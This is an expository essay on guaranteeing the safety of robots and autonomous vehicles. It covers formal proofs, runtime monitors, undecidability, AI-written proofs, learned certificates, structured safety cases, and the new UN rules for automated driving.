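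A larger set of models makes the robot more cautious, and the set has to include one that is close enough to the truth. If every model includes only ground traffic, none prepares the robot for a drone. Some researchers are working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions for cases where no candidate model fully describes the world. Manheim supports this work because of the problem Dietterich raised. The proponents also concede in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that their approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless those actions average out. They consider it a better fit for electrical grids and supply chains, and by that standard a home is a poor candidate.

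Delgrange proposes that robots also extend their models during use. When a robot encounters something new, a language model would write a short program describing how that thing might behave. A verifier would check the program against the robot's specification and report any problems, and the language model would revise the program as the robot observed more. If a blocked corridor made the old instructions impossible to follow, for example, the system would write new ones and check them. Each part of the world model would carry a measure of its reliability, so that the verifier could withhold certification from a route the robot had hardly seen.

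Delgrange proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments. He points to earlier work on the separate pieces, but writes that existing ways of verifying a machine as it learns require an accurate model, require fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. In his view, such assumptions fail in open-ended settings. Checking a program also doesn't show that it describes the real object correctly. If the language model mistakes a cradle for a laundry basket, a plan to pick it up and carry it downstairs may pass every check.

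### Monitoring the assumptions

The robot can also compare events with its model's predictions and switch to a fallback manoeuvre when they differ. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its engineers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat by adding three springs to the simulator. They haven't proven a limit on the approximation's error, but a monitor could detect when a ball bounces differently than predicted and switch to a backup. This would work because the ball's path is what matters in table tennis, and the monitor can measure it.

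In a home, the monitor may not measure what matters. Suppose someone has poured bleach into a drinking glass. Every distance, speed and force is as the model predicts, so the monitor raises no alarm and the robot serves the bleach. A chemical sensor would catch this case if the maker had thought of it. Dietterich recommends vision models trained on very varied images because they capture more of the differences that might matter, but he doesn't think they can guarantee safety.

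Making the monitor more sensitive causes more false alarms. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves something new, and the monitor raises the alarm for 99% of new things and 1% of familiar ones. In a million encounters, it would catch 99 of the 100 new things but raise about 10,000 false alarms, roughly 100 for each real one. A robot with 1,000 encounters a day would needlessly interrupt its work about ten times, and its owner might well switch the monitor off.

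### When stopping is unsafe

An alarm is useful only if the machine has something safe to do next. The delivery robot can brake to a stop, and Thumm and colleagues likewise treat a fully stopped robot arm as safe. But an arm that stops with a hand trapped under it may keep pressing on the hand, so they added a separate mechanism to limit the pressure after the first impact.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. This usually means stopping somewhere out of the way, which is harder than just stopping but often possible.

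A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. Suppose a small aircraft glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends. From a height of 1,000 metres it can glide 10 kilometres in still air, so its backup works only if there is a clear place to land within that distance. The backup has to find that place, allow for the wind, and land there, and any proof that it is safe needs a world model that covers all of this.

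A two-legged robot falls over if its motors simply switch off. If it weighs 50 kilograms and its centre of mass is a metre above the floor, the fall releases up to 490 joules. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but the limit for a blunt contact with the chest is 1.6 joules. To stop safely, the robot has to take another step. In a simple model that treats it as a weight balanced on a stick, the foot has to land a distance

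> x = v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is 9.8 m/s². At 1 m/s, that is 32 centimetres. If a cat is asleep there, the robot needs a different fallback.

Engineers can deal with this by always keeping a fallback available. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version of the Simplex architecture that looks a couple of steps ahead and switches to the backup before the machine leaves the region where the backup can still rescue it. The small aircraft would never fly out of gliding range of a landing place, and the two-legged robot would always keep a free spot for its next step.

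The design restricts the aircraft somewhat, since it can't cross a wide lake at low altitude. It also depends on the backup still working in the situation that triggered it. For example, a walking robot that detects an unfamiliar floor, perhaps one covered in marbles, has to step on that same floor to carry out its backup.

### What undecidability rules out

Some questions about a machine cannot be answered by any general method, even with a complete description of its surroundings. The best-known example is the halting problem. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that ran it on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted, making the prediction wrong.

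No algorithm can always tell whether a program will make a robot carry out a dangerous command. If "drive at full speed" is added to the end of a program that contains no driving commands, the robot carries out that command only if the original program stops. An algorithm that could always detect dangerous commands would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This rules out a single method that settles every case, but researchers can still prove properties of particular programs, as they have for controllers that follow the RSS distance rule. A real computer has limited memory, so in principle a verifier could check every state it can be in. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

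A robot combines software, which works in separate steps, with continuous motion. Engineers call this a hybrid system, and ask whether it can ever reach a given state, such as a collision. Kamireddy (2018), in *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis*, reports that researchers have reduced the halting problem to this question, even for systems whose motion and rules are linear. A method that answered the question for every such system would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. One way to do the reduction is to store numbers as distances, so that 1/2ⁿ metres represents the number n and halving the distance adds one. But after 40 additions the distance is about a hundredth of the width of an atom, which is too small for any robot to control.

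Small changes to the system can make the question decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly in a finite time. According to *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013), the question is decidable if the only continuous quantities are clocks, but undecidable if the clocks can pause like stopwatches. It is also decidable if the system resets a quantity whenever that quantity starts changing at a different rate. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) covers systems in which each quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range. Over a limited time, the question is decidable for these systems if no rate is negative, but undecidable if rates can be positive or negative, as they are for the distance between a robot and a person, which both grows and shrinks.

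Accepting a small numerical error helps more. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) shows that, for many systems, an algorithm can then decide whether the system is safe over a limited period of operation. It reports either that the system is safe or that an error of that size could make it unsafe. Even if a robot is safe as modelled, its maker would want to redesign it if a one-centimetre error could make it unsafe. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) similarly shows that, for continuous motion, a systematic search for proofs can always settle robust properties, which are roughly those whose truth doesn't depend on perfect precision.

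*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) extends part of this to hybrid systems with no time limit. If it is robustly true that a system can reach a given state, a proof exists and a computer can find it. An engineer could therefore confirm that a robot can collide with something, if it can. But to establish safety, the engineer has to show that the robot can't collide under any course of events. If it can't, the search for a collision may run forever, and the engineer can't tell whether running it longer would find one.

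Some of the difficulty remains even without unrealistic precision. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models (Full Version)* (2020) cites an undecidability proof for robust hybrid systems. It also proves that for some simple systems with random timing, no algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching a given state.

Proponents of formal methods can reply that a maker only needs to design one useful robot that it can verify, rather than verify every possible robot. SARA shield supports this reply. Thumm and colleagues note that, in general, nobody can calculate exactly which states a system can reach, so they use a sound overapproximation, which includes every reachable state and may include others. This sometimes makes the arm brake unnecessarily, but in such a design the guarantee holds despite undecidability.

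The reply works well for software and less well for physical quantities. A designer can reset a timer when its rate changes, but can't reset the distance between a robot and a child. Designers also don't control what a family keeps in its kitchen. A verifier could answer every question about a model of that kitchen, and the robot could still serve bleach if the model was built on the assumption that drinking glasses contain drinks.

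## Will AI-written proofs change what can be guaranteed?

Even if a designer makes a robot easy to verify, someone has to write the proof, and that has always been expensive. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the correctness proof for CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine instructions, has eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it. It was therefore worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography.

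Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will make proofs easy to produce, and that it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 9,991, but anyone can check that 97 × 103 is right. A proof checker's core, the kernel, is a small program that confirms that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the kernel but not the AI.

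In 2024 Steve Omohundro, who had proposed with Max Tegmark to derive world models from physics, reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026. He thought many safety applications would follow.

### What AI has proved so far

The experts were right about theorem proving. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, later found that it no longer needed this help. They gave the agent 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from Iris, a framework for proving that programs work correctly when several of their parts share memory. A single lemma can take an expert days. The agent proved all of them, with up to 30 attempts at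 each. After each failure, the system reported which step the kernel had rejected. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests, which were mostly easier.

People had already written the lemmas, so the agent didn't have to decide what to prove. The human proofs are also public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

AI has made similar progress in pure mathematics. An Anthropic model rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The company had expected this to take several years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines long. Hindustan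 Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and had "full confidence" in it.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a proof works. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, told the Associated Press that reaching a real understanding would be a long and difficult process (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). A robot's maker has less need to understand every step, as long as the theorem is true and its assumptions are clear.

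The kernel could have a bug, and Lean has had bugs before. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages so that one can catch another's mistakes. This helps, but separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson found.

### Proofs about working software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program crash. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million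 such inputs, too many to test. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The guarantees cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, so a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, in a modelled version of Linux. A robot's software usually does several things at once, but the Iris results suggest that AI can handle proofs about such software too.

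Proofs that take little work to write help most directly with the assumption that the delivery robot's software does what its proof describes. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified programs were in the unproved code around the proved part. If proofs take little work, the robot's maker can prove that kind of code correct too, and can redo the proof after every software update. Claude has already done something similar by fixing bugs in the libraries and writing new proofs for the corrected versions.

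The maker also has to ensure that the proof is about the code that actually runs. FlashProve, another Anthropic project, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that FlashProve consists of a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that its developers won't promise that the three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to find out. The library proofs avoid part of this problem because they are about the compiled machine code.

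### Learned certificates for physical control

A proof about a moving machine often depends on finding one suitable function. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state of the machine. The number is zero at the state where the machine should end up and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every path the machine can follow. If engineers can find such a function, they know the machine will not drift away from that state.

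This function is an example of a certificate. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, describes certificates as objects that are far cheaper to check than to find. For a complicated machine, nobody can write one by hand, but a neural network can learn one:

1. The network proposes a function V.
2. A checker looks for a state in which V doesn't decrease.
3. If the checker finds one, it returns that state as a counterexample. The network trains on it and proposes another function.
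4. If the checker can show that no such state exists, the proof is complete.

Suppose a drone has to hover at a point 40 centimetres from a bridge. Let x be how far it has drifted from that point towards the bridge, in metres, and v its speed in that direction. Its controller gives it an acceleration of −x − v, which pulls it back and slows it down.

The first proposal is V = x² + v². Its rate of change is −2v², which is zero whenever the drone is momentarily still. The checker therefore returns a counterexample, such as x = 0.3 and v = 0.

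The second proposal is V = x² + xv + v². Its rate of change is −x² − xv − v², or −V. Since V also equals ¾x² + (v + x/2)², it is positive everywhere except at the target, so V always decreases until the drone gets there. If the drone starts at rest 30 centimetres from its target, V starts at 0.09 and can only fall. V is never less than ¾x², so x cannot exceed √(0.09/0.75), or about 35 centimetres, and the drone doesn't touch the bridge.

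When V is a neural network, the checker needs the same bounding and splitting methods as other network verifiers. The work can grow very quickly with the number of quantities that describe the system's state. If a simple checker divides each quantity into 100 intervals, it has 10,000 combinations to check for the drone, which has two quantities, and a trillion for a machine with six. At a million combinations per second, the drone takes a hundredth of a second and the other machine takes 12 days. Better checkers divide the states finely only where they need to. Even so, the certificates in the 2026 verification competition had at most six inputs describing the state, while a robot arm with seven joints has 14 quantities, a position and a speed for each joint.

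A certificate's guarantee also depends on how accurately its equations describe the drone's motion. If a steady wind accelerates the drone towards the bridge at 0.5 m/s², the controller balances the wind only when x is half a metre, so the drone hits the bridge first. The proof is correct, but its equations leave out wind. An AI could look for a new certificate that covers wind up to some limit, but someone would have to find out how hard the wind blows beside that bridge.

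### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out to apply such methods to physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme first directed by David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Some teams would build mathematical tools, others would train specialised AI to use them, and others apply the results to cyber-physical systems such as power grids, in which software controls physical processes.

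The programme then changed in three steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARIA stops choosing a team to develop specialised AI and puts more money and ambition into the tools |
| 2026 | It cancels the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, while existing projects continue |
| May 2026 | A new programme thesis makes cybersecurity the first application |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains the first step. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the skills the specialised AI was meant to provide. The £18 million set aside to train the specialised AI went to the tools, which would now also serve software, hardware and other fields.

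ARIA gives several reasons for turning to cybersecurity. AI is getting better at cyberattacks, which makes secure software urgent. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and people can learn from mistakes faster in information technology. An American military programme had already put verified software on a helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by testers. Finally, the physical demonstrations were meant to promote a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but ARIA now says events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

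None of this shows that physical guarantees are infeasible. ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged, and the new thesis still lists robots in human environments among possible applications. But the cancelled phase might have produced evidence about how well the methods work outside software, and the programme is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple's point about faster feedback suggests that physical applications take longer, even if they are possible.

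An AI that writes proofs quickly can't replace the knowledge of people who work in an industry. To use AI safely in the supply of medicines, for example, the team on one ARIA project interviewed more than 80 people who work in that industry and built mathematical models of what they do.

### Do cheap proofs leave the harder work?

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from a formal verification company, argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann similarly argues that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as the search for proofs grows.

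How much this limits the time saved depends on the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety argument for a software library takes 100 weeks of work, 95 of them spent on the proof. If AI did all the work of the proof, 5 weeks would remain. For the delivery robot, the proof might take only 20 of the 100 weeks, which would leave 80 weeks of measuring brakes, testing sensors, recording pedestrians and agreeing on the rules.

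A valid proof can also answer the wrong question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. The proof passes Lean's checks, but Superinteressante reports that mathematicians disagree about whether it answers the original question. A model that contradicts itself is even worse. Suppose an AI writes a model which assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, but also that some children run at 4. Every statement follows from those assumptions, including that the robot never hits anyone, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

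AI can also help write specifications. Claude did so when it turned fuzz tests into formal statements, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes an automatic process that produced 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs without expert annotation. These specifications are useful only if they capture what the programs are supposed to do.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives some idea of how well AI can infer the rules a program should follow. Anthropic asked a model to find 21 known bugs, each of which broke such a rule. In some trials Anthropic gave the model the rule, and in others the model had to infer it from the code.

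| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

The model could infer enough to find about half of the bugs, and giving it the rule let it find nearly all the others. A newer model found 15 by code review without the rules. It may have memorised some of them from its training data, but it found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked. An older model found only one of those nine.

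Software is a favourable case because the code contains clues to what the programmer wanted. Even there, Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. A street contains fewer clues, but an AI could still help the delivery robot's maker by suggesting how the assumptions might fail, such as on smooth stone on a hill or when children run at the robot for fun. Ammann wants tools that do this by showing people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Someone would still have to measure how well the brakes work on the stone, and people would have to decide how much speed to give up to protect the children.

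The maker would also have to trust the AI more when it criticises a specification than when it writes a proof. The kernel rejects a proof with a mistake in it, but no kernel can detect that the AI failed to mention running children. Ammann accepts that the benefit of using AI in this work still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. The maker can ask several AI systems to look for gaps, but they may miss the same ones, especially if they learned from similar data. Keeping the specification and assumptions short enough for people to read also helps. The delivery robot's fit on a page, even if the proof runs to a million lines, but a household robot might need thousands of rules.

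## How do proof and testing fit together in a working safety case?

The delivery robot's assumptions fit on a page, so its maker can build the whole safety case around them. The proof shows that the robot hits nobody while the assumptions hold. Tests and field records show how often they hold. Drawn as a tree, the case looks like this:

- Claim: the robot very rarely hits a person while it is moving.
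  - If all the assumptions below hold, it never does. Evidence: the proof, checked by computer.
  - The brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. Evidence: tests on smooth stone, on slopes and with worn tyres, and a log of every stop.
  - The sensors detect every person within 4 metres. Evidence: staged encounters in fog and with people in dark coats.
  - Nobody approaches faster than 2 metres per second. Evidence: recordings from street cameras.
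  - The brakes act within 0.2 seconds. Evidence: proofs about the software and timing tests on the real computer.
  - The robot stays on dry, gently sloping pavements in daylight. Evidence: position and weather records from robots in service.

Daylight and dry pavements don't appear in the proof. The last branch is needed because the maker tested the other assumptions only inside the operational design domain. The test results may not apply outside it, so time outside the domain counts as a failure in its own right.

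### Adding the failure probabilities

Suppose the robot has to stop for someone once per delivery. For this calculation, an assumption fails if it is false during that encounter. All the numbers in the table are invented, but the detection figure matches the earlier example in which a camera and a laser scanner both miss one person in 200,000.

| Assumption | Failures per million deliveries, top speed 2 m/s | Failures per million deliveries, top speed 1.2 m/s |
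|---|---|---|
| Braking rate | 2 | 2 |
| Detection range | 5 | 5 |
| Pedestrian speed | 20 | 1 |
| Braking delay | 1 | 1 |
| Operational design domain | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 31 | 12 |

According to the proof, the robot can hit someone only if at least one assumption is false. The residual risk is therefore at most 31 collisions per million deliveries, mostly from running children. If the robot travels at 1.2 m/s, the proof covers people who approach at up to 4 m/s. Those who approach faster are mainly cyclists on the pavement, and the bound falls to 12 collisions per million deliveries. A fleet that makes 10 million deliveries a year would then average at most 120 collisions a year, instead of at most 310. The table also shows that the maker should work on detection next.

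The addition is valid even if the failures are related. For any two events A and B,

> P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

so the sum of the two probabilities can be too high but never too low. Suppose the robot sometimes strays onto a frosty pavement, where its brakes are also too weak. The total counts such a delivery twice. If every other failure in the last column happened during one of the 5 deliveries with a detection failure, something would go wrong in only 5 deliveries per million. If no two failures ever coincided, it would be 12. The maker can claim 12 without knowing which is closer to the truth.

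Independence still matters lower in the tree, because the 5 for detection combines two sensors.

The bound is probably far too pessimistic, because most failures hurt nobody. Slightly weak brakes cause a collision only if someone keeps walking straight at the robot until the last moment. If one encounter in ten with weak brakes ends in a collision, the braking branch contributes 0.2 per million instead of 2. This step doesn't assume independence either, but the one-in-ten figure has to come from encounters in which the brakes are weak. A figure from ordinary encounters could be too low, since the ice that weakens the brakes may also make people slip towards the robot.

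The maker also has to allow for the possibility that the tests understate a risk by chance. If each of the five figures is an upper limit with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 25%, because the five 5% chances add up. For 95% confidence in the total, each figure needs 99% confidence. Since ln 0.01 is about −4.6, the 3/n rule becomes 4.6/n, and a limit of one fast pedestrian per million encounters takes 4.6 million recorded encounters with no fast pedestrian.

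The addition does need a complete list of assumptions. If a customer straps on a parcel that sticks out half a metre in front, the robot can hit someone even though every assumption in the table is true. The total of 12 doesn't include collisions like this.

### What would defeat each branch

A tree like this makes it fairly clear what a piece of bad news means:

| New evidence | What it defeats | What still stands |
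|---|---|---|
| A robot slows by only 1.7 m/s every second on a repaved hill | The braking branch, on that kind of stone | The proof and the other branches |
| The sensors first detect a man in a long dark coat at 3 metres | The detection branch | The brake tests and the recordings of pedestrians |
| Cameras record many more fast cyclists after a cycle lane closes | The figure for pedestrian speed | The proof, which the maker can reuse with a higher speed limit for people |
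| The scanner's software sometimes repeats an old measurement | The branch on braking delay, and possibly detection | The brake tests |
| Robots have been working on frosty mornings | The domain branch, and the other test results for those mornings | The case for dry days |
| A robot hits someone although the logs show that every assumption held | The proof, the list of assumptions or the logs | Nothing, until the maker finds out why |

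The last row is the most serious because a single such collision shows that something is wrong at the top of the tree. A collision on the repaved hill still injures someone, but the case already allowed for some braking failures.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), by Bloomfield and Rushby, describes a strict way to build a safety case's tree of claims. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be too. The remaining doubt is then about the evidence at the bottom of the tree, where people can examine it.

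The robot's assumptions already imply "no collision", but the brake tests don't imply that the brakes will work on every surface, because good results on ten surfaces don't guarantee a good result on an eleventh. Assurance 2.0 requires the maker to add a side claim that makes this step valid, such as "no pavement in the domain is more slippery than the worst of the ten", and then find evidence for it. Looking for that evidence often reveals that it doesn't exist yet, for example because nobody has surveyed the pavements.

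Evidence supports a claim more strongly when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose the worry is that the brakes fall short in one stop out of 100 on smooth stone. A clean record on rough concrete would be about as likely whether or not that is true, so it hardly helps. But if the brakes did fall short that often, 500 clean stops in a row on smooth stone would happen only about 0.7% of the time.

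Assurance 2.0 calls a specific reason for doubt a defeater and gives it a place in the tree. One example is "A parcel may stick out in front." The maker can refute it with evidence (the parcel bay's lid won't close if a parcel sticks out), change the design, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Refuted defeaters stay on record so that the next reviewer with the same worry can see the answer. Many small residual doubts can add up to a large one, so someone has to judge them together. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision, which is a high standard for anything that works on a public street.

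*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way to draw safety cases, shows how an argument is organised but gives little guidance on judging whether the evidence is good enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much "credit" a safety case takes for the reliability of its AI components. The robot's case takes no credit for the network that plans its path, because the guard can override it. It takes a lot of credit for any network that helps detect people, so an assessor should probably spend most of their time on detection.

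### The BIG argument

A tree about collisions says nothing about who gets hit, or whether the robots should be on the pavement at all. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place the technical evidence inside a wider case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the researchers developed it at the University of York. The case has these layers:

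| Layer | What it has to show | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are shared fairly | People who never order parcels don't bear most of the risk |
| System | The whole machine is safe enough, inside and outside its intended conditions | The guard stops the robot in time, and the robot has a safe response to sudden frost |
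| AI model | Each learned component meets the requirements that the system places on it | The detector finds people at 4 metres |

The model layer has one kind of argument for networks trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. The robot's proof would belong mainly in the system layer.

The model's requirements are derived from the system's. In one of the York examples, a satellite carries a neural network that detects wildfires. The hazard is that firefighters miss an emergency, so the requirements include detecting 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images and locating each to within 200 metres. Another requirement limits false alarms to the existing service's average of 52 a month, because crews responding to false alarms are unavailable for real fires.

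The ethics layer adds the question of who bears the robot's risk. Suppose all 5 detection failures per million deliveries involve wheelchair users, whose outline the detector has rarely seen. The total would still be 12, but Habli and colleagues would ask the maker to justify this distribution or change it. They specifically want to rule out arrangements in which some group bears risk and gets no benefit.

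The system layer also covers how people work in practice. In intensive care, nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give it before the prescription is written. An AI that insisted on the prescription could delay treatment, and testing it against the official procedure would not reveal the problem because it would be following that procedure.

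Each layer adds claims, which makes the safety case larger. Fairness also has no physical parameter comparable to a braking rate, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements are scarce.

### Confirmation bias

All these methods require someone to argue that a machine is safe, and that person's employer usually wants to sell it. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that arguing for safety invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

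A good operating record can make the people writing a safety case less careful. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway.

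Numbers don't remove the bias. Suppose the robot's maker needs a total of at most 10 per million and has 12. Its engineers will recheck the detection figure and may find a good reason to lower it from 5 to 3. They are much less likely to recheck the figure of 1 for braking delay, which might turn out to be 4. The total can therefore end up too low even if every correction is honest.

Leveson's remedy is for engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe, instead of arguing that it is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and keep them short. Assurance 2.0 makes the search for faults part of the argument tree by including defeaters, which are objections to the argument. This should help, but a team can fill the tree with weak objections that it knows how to answer, so it matters who writes them. An outsider who earns nothing from the robot's release and gets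 credit for each serious defeater has more reason to search thoroughly.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. They think attitude matters most, and want engineers to keep revising the case as they learn how the system performs in use.

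### The UN rules on automated driving

Despite that gap in the evidence, regulators have made the safety case central to the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The rules come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that write their own vehicle standards, including the United States, and each country has to bring it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The estimate in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for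 driverless vehicles*, that the framework would enter into force in about a month, was therefore too early for this regulation.

Manufacturers have to provide several things, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks;
- virtual, track and road tests;
- a safety case showing that the system can do the whole driving task safely;
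- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service.

UN News adds that auditors must check the management system and that the vehicles must record safety data. The driving must be at least as safe as that of a competent human driver. The law firm Bennett Jones writes in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the vehicles may not rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. This restriction keeps the test results relevant to the software on the road.

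None of these summaries lists formal proof among the requirements. A manufacturer could presumably include one in its safety case, but it would still have to do all three kinds of test. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of requirement, using examples from an older UN regulation. Some are specific, such as a minimum following distance, and manufacturers show that they meet them with a large table of test results. Others are general and need a convincing argument supported by figures. This distinction suggests that a proof would be most useful for the specific kind, where it could cover every combination of speeds at once and leave the tests to check braking, sensing and reaction time.

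The forum's draft guidance does not favour any one way of defining the competent driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and lets the choice depend on the structure of the manufacturer's argument. That flexibility is useful for unusual designs, but it also lets a manufacturer choose the comparison that suits it. The proposed guidance on independent tests provides a check. Assessors may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and may test inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. For the delivery robot, an assessor could test the claim "detects every person within 4 metres" using a person in a long dark coat.

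Monitoring could also check a proof's assumptions. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Following distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. A regulator that tracked following distance could notice cars driving too close together before anyone died. But crashes are so rare that most of the warnings would be false alarms.

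The guidance, which the forum is due to adopt in March 2027, isn't finished. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors. Japan has proposed looking at end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. These are hard to fit into a tree like the robot's, because if no separate component reports where people are, the maker can't test the detection branch without adding a guard that has its own sensors.

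### Standards for autonomous products and for aircraft

Industry standards give more detail on what a case should contain. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, but it doesn't require a set number of test miles and lets the maker choose the evidence, which can include a proof. The technical specification ISO/TS 5083 is specific to automated driving and is available in Britain as BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025).

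DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, including proof. They must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never confirms a false claim, and justify every assumption. This works for conventional software, where engineers can trace each line of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace the parameters of a neural network that way.

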